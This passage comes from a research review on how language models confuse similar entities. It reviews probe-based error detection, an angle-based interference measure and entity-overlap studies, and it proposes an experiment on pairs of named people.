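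| What the detector uses | Associated errors, Llama 3 8B | Other errors, Llama 3 8B | Associated errors, Mistral 7B | Other errors, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

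Associated errors are hard to detect because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors at the name had about the same length for both, and the same steps mattered for the answer. For other errors, the name's vectors were shorter and less information travelled from the name to the last token.

The probes' high scores on other errors may be weak evidence that they detect truth. These errors mostly concern obscure subjects, and Wikipedia page views alone detected them almost as well as the probes did. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting that the model knows little about the subject.

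Training a model to decline had the same problem. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions on which it would otherwise make one of the other errors. It then declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of those that led to associated errors. This was slightly less than the 29.5 per cent it declined of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33 per cent of the questions that led to them.

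If a model gives Moscow as Bukovsky's place of death because his name activates facts about Mayakovsky, the answer depends on the name, so it would probably count as an associated error. Current detectors would then likely miss it. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't record whether wrong answers were true of someone else. In the example about Obama, the wrong answer, Chicago, is a city linked to Obama himself, but by a different relation from the one in the question. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average over correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it, and some conflations could too.

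### Predicting errors from angles

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict errors before giving the model the question. They hypothesized that a model has trouble combining two concepts if it represents them in similar directions. More overlap leaves less tolerance for noise, as with overlapping keys in an associative memory, so they expected the most errors where the active features lie close together.

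They call their measure compositional interference. For n directions a₁ to aₙ, it is

CI = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over every other direction j

The formula adds up each direction's overlaps with all the others, and CI comes from the largest total. With two directions, CI is half the absolute cosine between them. The researchers calculate CI from the separate parts of a question. For "birth year of the author of *1984*", they take one vector from a question about who wrote *1984* and another from a question about when George Orwell was born.

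They first tested the measure on small transformers that they trained to carry out commands such as "jump twice" from the SCAN benchmark. In the 13 settings where the models' accuracy was not close to 0% or 100%, CI's correlation with correct answers was between −0.04 and −0.28. In 11 of those settings, CI correlated more strongly with correct answers than did either the frequency of the words in training or how often they occurred together.

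To see whether CI reflects more than the training data, the researchers compared 75 models trained on the same commands from different random starting points. They ranked the commands by each model's angles and checked how well each ranking predicted every model's errors. For each model, they then ordered the 75 rankings from worst to best predictor of its errors. A model's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with the 38th expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, so most of what the angles predicted was common to all the models.

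The next test used two-step questions like the one about George Orwell, limited to those where the model could answer each step separately. The correlation between CI and correct answers was −0.21 for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-14B, and −0.15 for OLMo-7B. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in individual answers. When the researchers grouped the questions by CI and averaged accuracy within each group, the magnitude of the correlation rose to about 0.9 for OLMo and Qwen. So CI is good at identifying groups of questions that are harder on average, but much worse at predicting which ones the model will get wrong.

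The result also depended on how the researchers prepared the vectors. Questions of one type tend to form a cluster, and the clusters differ in difficulty and typical angles. Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average vector before calculating CI. Without this step, the correlation for Llama 3.2 3B changed from −0.21 to +0.18, so higher interference appeared to go with better answers.

The last test used factual questions in ten languages. For this test, CI compares the vector for a fact in English with a set of directions typical of the other language. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well ranking by CI puts errors near the top of the list. A random order would score the same as the error rate.

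| Language | Correlation of CI with correct answers | Error rate | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | −0.288 | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Japanese | −0.267 | 0.610 | 0.697 |
| Spanish | −0.261 | 0.326 | 0.509 |
| Vietnamese | −0.191 | 0.628 | 0.715 |
| Hungarian | −0.186 | 0.541 | 0.659 |
| Ukrainian | −0.181 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| French | −0.126 | 0.349 | 0.494 |
| Russian | −0.125 | 0.331 | 0.495 |
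| Korean | −0.088 | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Chinese | −0.081 | 0.587 | 0.650 |

All ten correlations have the expected sign and are statistically significant, but those for Korean and Chinese are very weak. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, CI beat a random list in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, all except Chinese in Qwen, though the improvement for Japanese in Llama 2 was not significant. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may store some facts directly in Chinese because it trained on a lot of Chinese text. If so, the angle between an English fact and the Chinese language would be irrelevant.

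Predictions for whole topics, such as national capitals, were less consistent. Across 20 topics per language, the rank correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.68 for Ukrainian and about −0.5 for Korean, Hungarian, Dutch and Spanish. It was close to zero for Russian and Chinese and slightly positive for Vietnamese.

These experiments are good evidence that angles measured beforehand help predict later errors. But they tested concepts that a model has to combine, such as a fact and the Dutch it must answer in. The two Vladimirs are alternatives, since a question about Bukovsky requires nothing about Mayakovsky. The researchers also scored answers only as right or wrong, so even a CI that predicted every error would not show whose fact the model gave instead. They could compare CI with frequency only in the small SCAN models, because the training data of large models is rarely public.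 In the language tests, therefore, a fact's angle might partly reflect how well the model knows it.

### Overlap between entities in a text

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a case closer to conflation, in which the entities do compete. For each question about a list of entities and tasks, they tried to predict whether the model would err, using the entity's place in the list and the overlap between the entities' vectors. Place alone gave an AUROC of 0.593 to 0.843 across seven models. Adding overlap barely changed it (by −0.0005 to +0.0048). The entity with the most similar vector was the source of 12 to 19 per cent of wrong answers, no more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. Wrong answers also came no more often than chance from the right entity's neighbours in the list.

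Across models, by contrast, models with less overlap between entities could track more pairs, with a correlation of −0.52. But models from the same family tend to resemble each other, and the 29 models came from only ten families. After Ravulapalli and Chadha allowed for this, the difference in overlap between older and newer models was uncertain. A difference between models also doesn't necessarily explain individual errors. Better training data could give newer models both less overlap and better recall.

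The negative result for single errors could be because the model uses tags based on order, which don't depend on how alike two names are. It could also be because the test included too few similar entities to show whether high overlap leads to errors. After the researchers removed the effect of position from the vectors, the average squared cosine between entities was below 0.01, so the lists probably contained few pairs as alike as the two Vladimirs.

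### A test on pairs of named entities

A decisive test would choose pairs of real people, calculate their similarity first and only then question the model. The pairs should separate spelling from shared background, as in this design:

| | Similar surnames | Different surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Both writers | Mayakovsky and Bukovsky | Mayakovsky and Kirsanov |
| A writer and a composer | Mayakovsky and Myaskovsky | Mayakovsky and Rachmaninoff |

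Each cell would need hundreds of pairs, and the cells would need to cover similar ranges of fame and of how often the two people appear in the same texts. Researchers could measure both from the training data if they used a model whose data is public, such as OLMo.

The questions have to make it possible to tell which entity a wrong answer came from. Place of death doesn't work for these Russians because Mayakovsky, Kirsanov and Myaskovsky all died in Moscow. Birthplace is better, since Mayakovsky was born in Baghdati, Georgia, and Kirsanov in Odessa. The model should also be able to recall the fact it might misattribute, such as Mayakovsky's birthplace when the question is about Bukovsky.

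Before asking the model any questions, the researchers would record two kinds of similarity for each pair of entities. The first is the whitened overlap of their keys, which predicts how far a knowledge edit leaks. The second is the similarity of their vectors in the directions that carry the relevant attribute. Methods like those in RAVEL could find these directions. The researchers should choose the layers on a separate set of pairs, so that they can't pick whichever layer happens to fit the results.

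Both measures need correcting first. In seven of the eight models Ravulapalli and Chadha checked, position in the list accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in the entities' raw vectors, which made nearly all entities look alike. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounted for 54 per cent of the remaining variation. Putting every person's name in the same position, subtracting the average vector for people of that kind and rescaling the coordinates would reduce these problems.

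The researchers would then question the model without web search, in several wordings, and record which person each wrong answer fits. Outright conflations may be rare. If they occurred in 2 per cent of answers, 1,000 questions would yield only about 20. A more sensitive measure would use the probability of the other person's attribute even when the model doesn't choose it:

pull of A on B = log P(A's attribute, asked about B) − average log P(A's attribute, asked about people similar to B)

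The comparison group would match B in profession, nationality and fame but not especially resemble A. Suppose the model gives "Odessa" a probability of 0.08 for a poet whose vector is close to Kirsanov's, and 0.02 for each matched poet. The pull is then log 4, about 1.4. If "Odessa" were just a common guess for Soviet poets, the pull would be zero.

As with leaks from edits, the researchers should measure the pull in both directions. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so they would have to use fame or the whitened overlap to predict any difference between the directions.

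Finally, the researchers would predict the pull for new pairs, first from spelling, profession and frequency alone and then with the similarity of the vectors added. The possible results have different meanings:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Similarity improves the prediction, and the wrong answers belong to the predicted person | The vectors can show beforehand which people a model will confuse |
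| Similarity predicts more errors, but they belong to no one in particular | The measure detects people the model knows poorly |
| Similarity predicts the pull, but no better than spelling, profession and frequency | A list of similar names would be as useful as a look inside the model |
| Similarity within the relevant attribute predicts the pull, but overlap of keys does not | Measures of how edits leak are a poor guide to existing confusions |
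| Neither measure predicts the pull, although conflations are common | The two people become confused at a layer or token that the measures missed |

Vector similarity could help cause conflation even if it doesn't improve predictions beyond spelling alone. Similar spelling may produce similar vectors, which then lead the model to confuse the entities. Adjusting for spelling would then hide the role of the vectors, even though a model with better-separated vectors would make fewer mistakes.

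An intervention could settle whether the closeness of Bukovsky's and Mayakovsky's vectors causes the confusion or is only a sign of it. Researchers would shift Bukovsky's vector away from Mayakovsky's, only in the directions that carry birthplace, and ask the model where Bukovsky was born. As a control, they would shift the vector equally far in random directions. Closeness would be a cause if the first shift made "Baghdati" less likely without changing Bukovsky's other facts, and the random shifts did not make "Baghdati" less likely.
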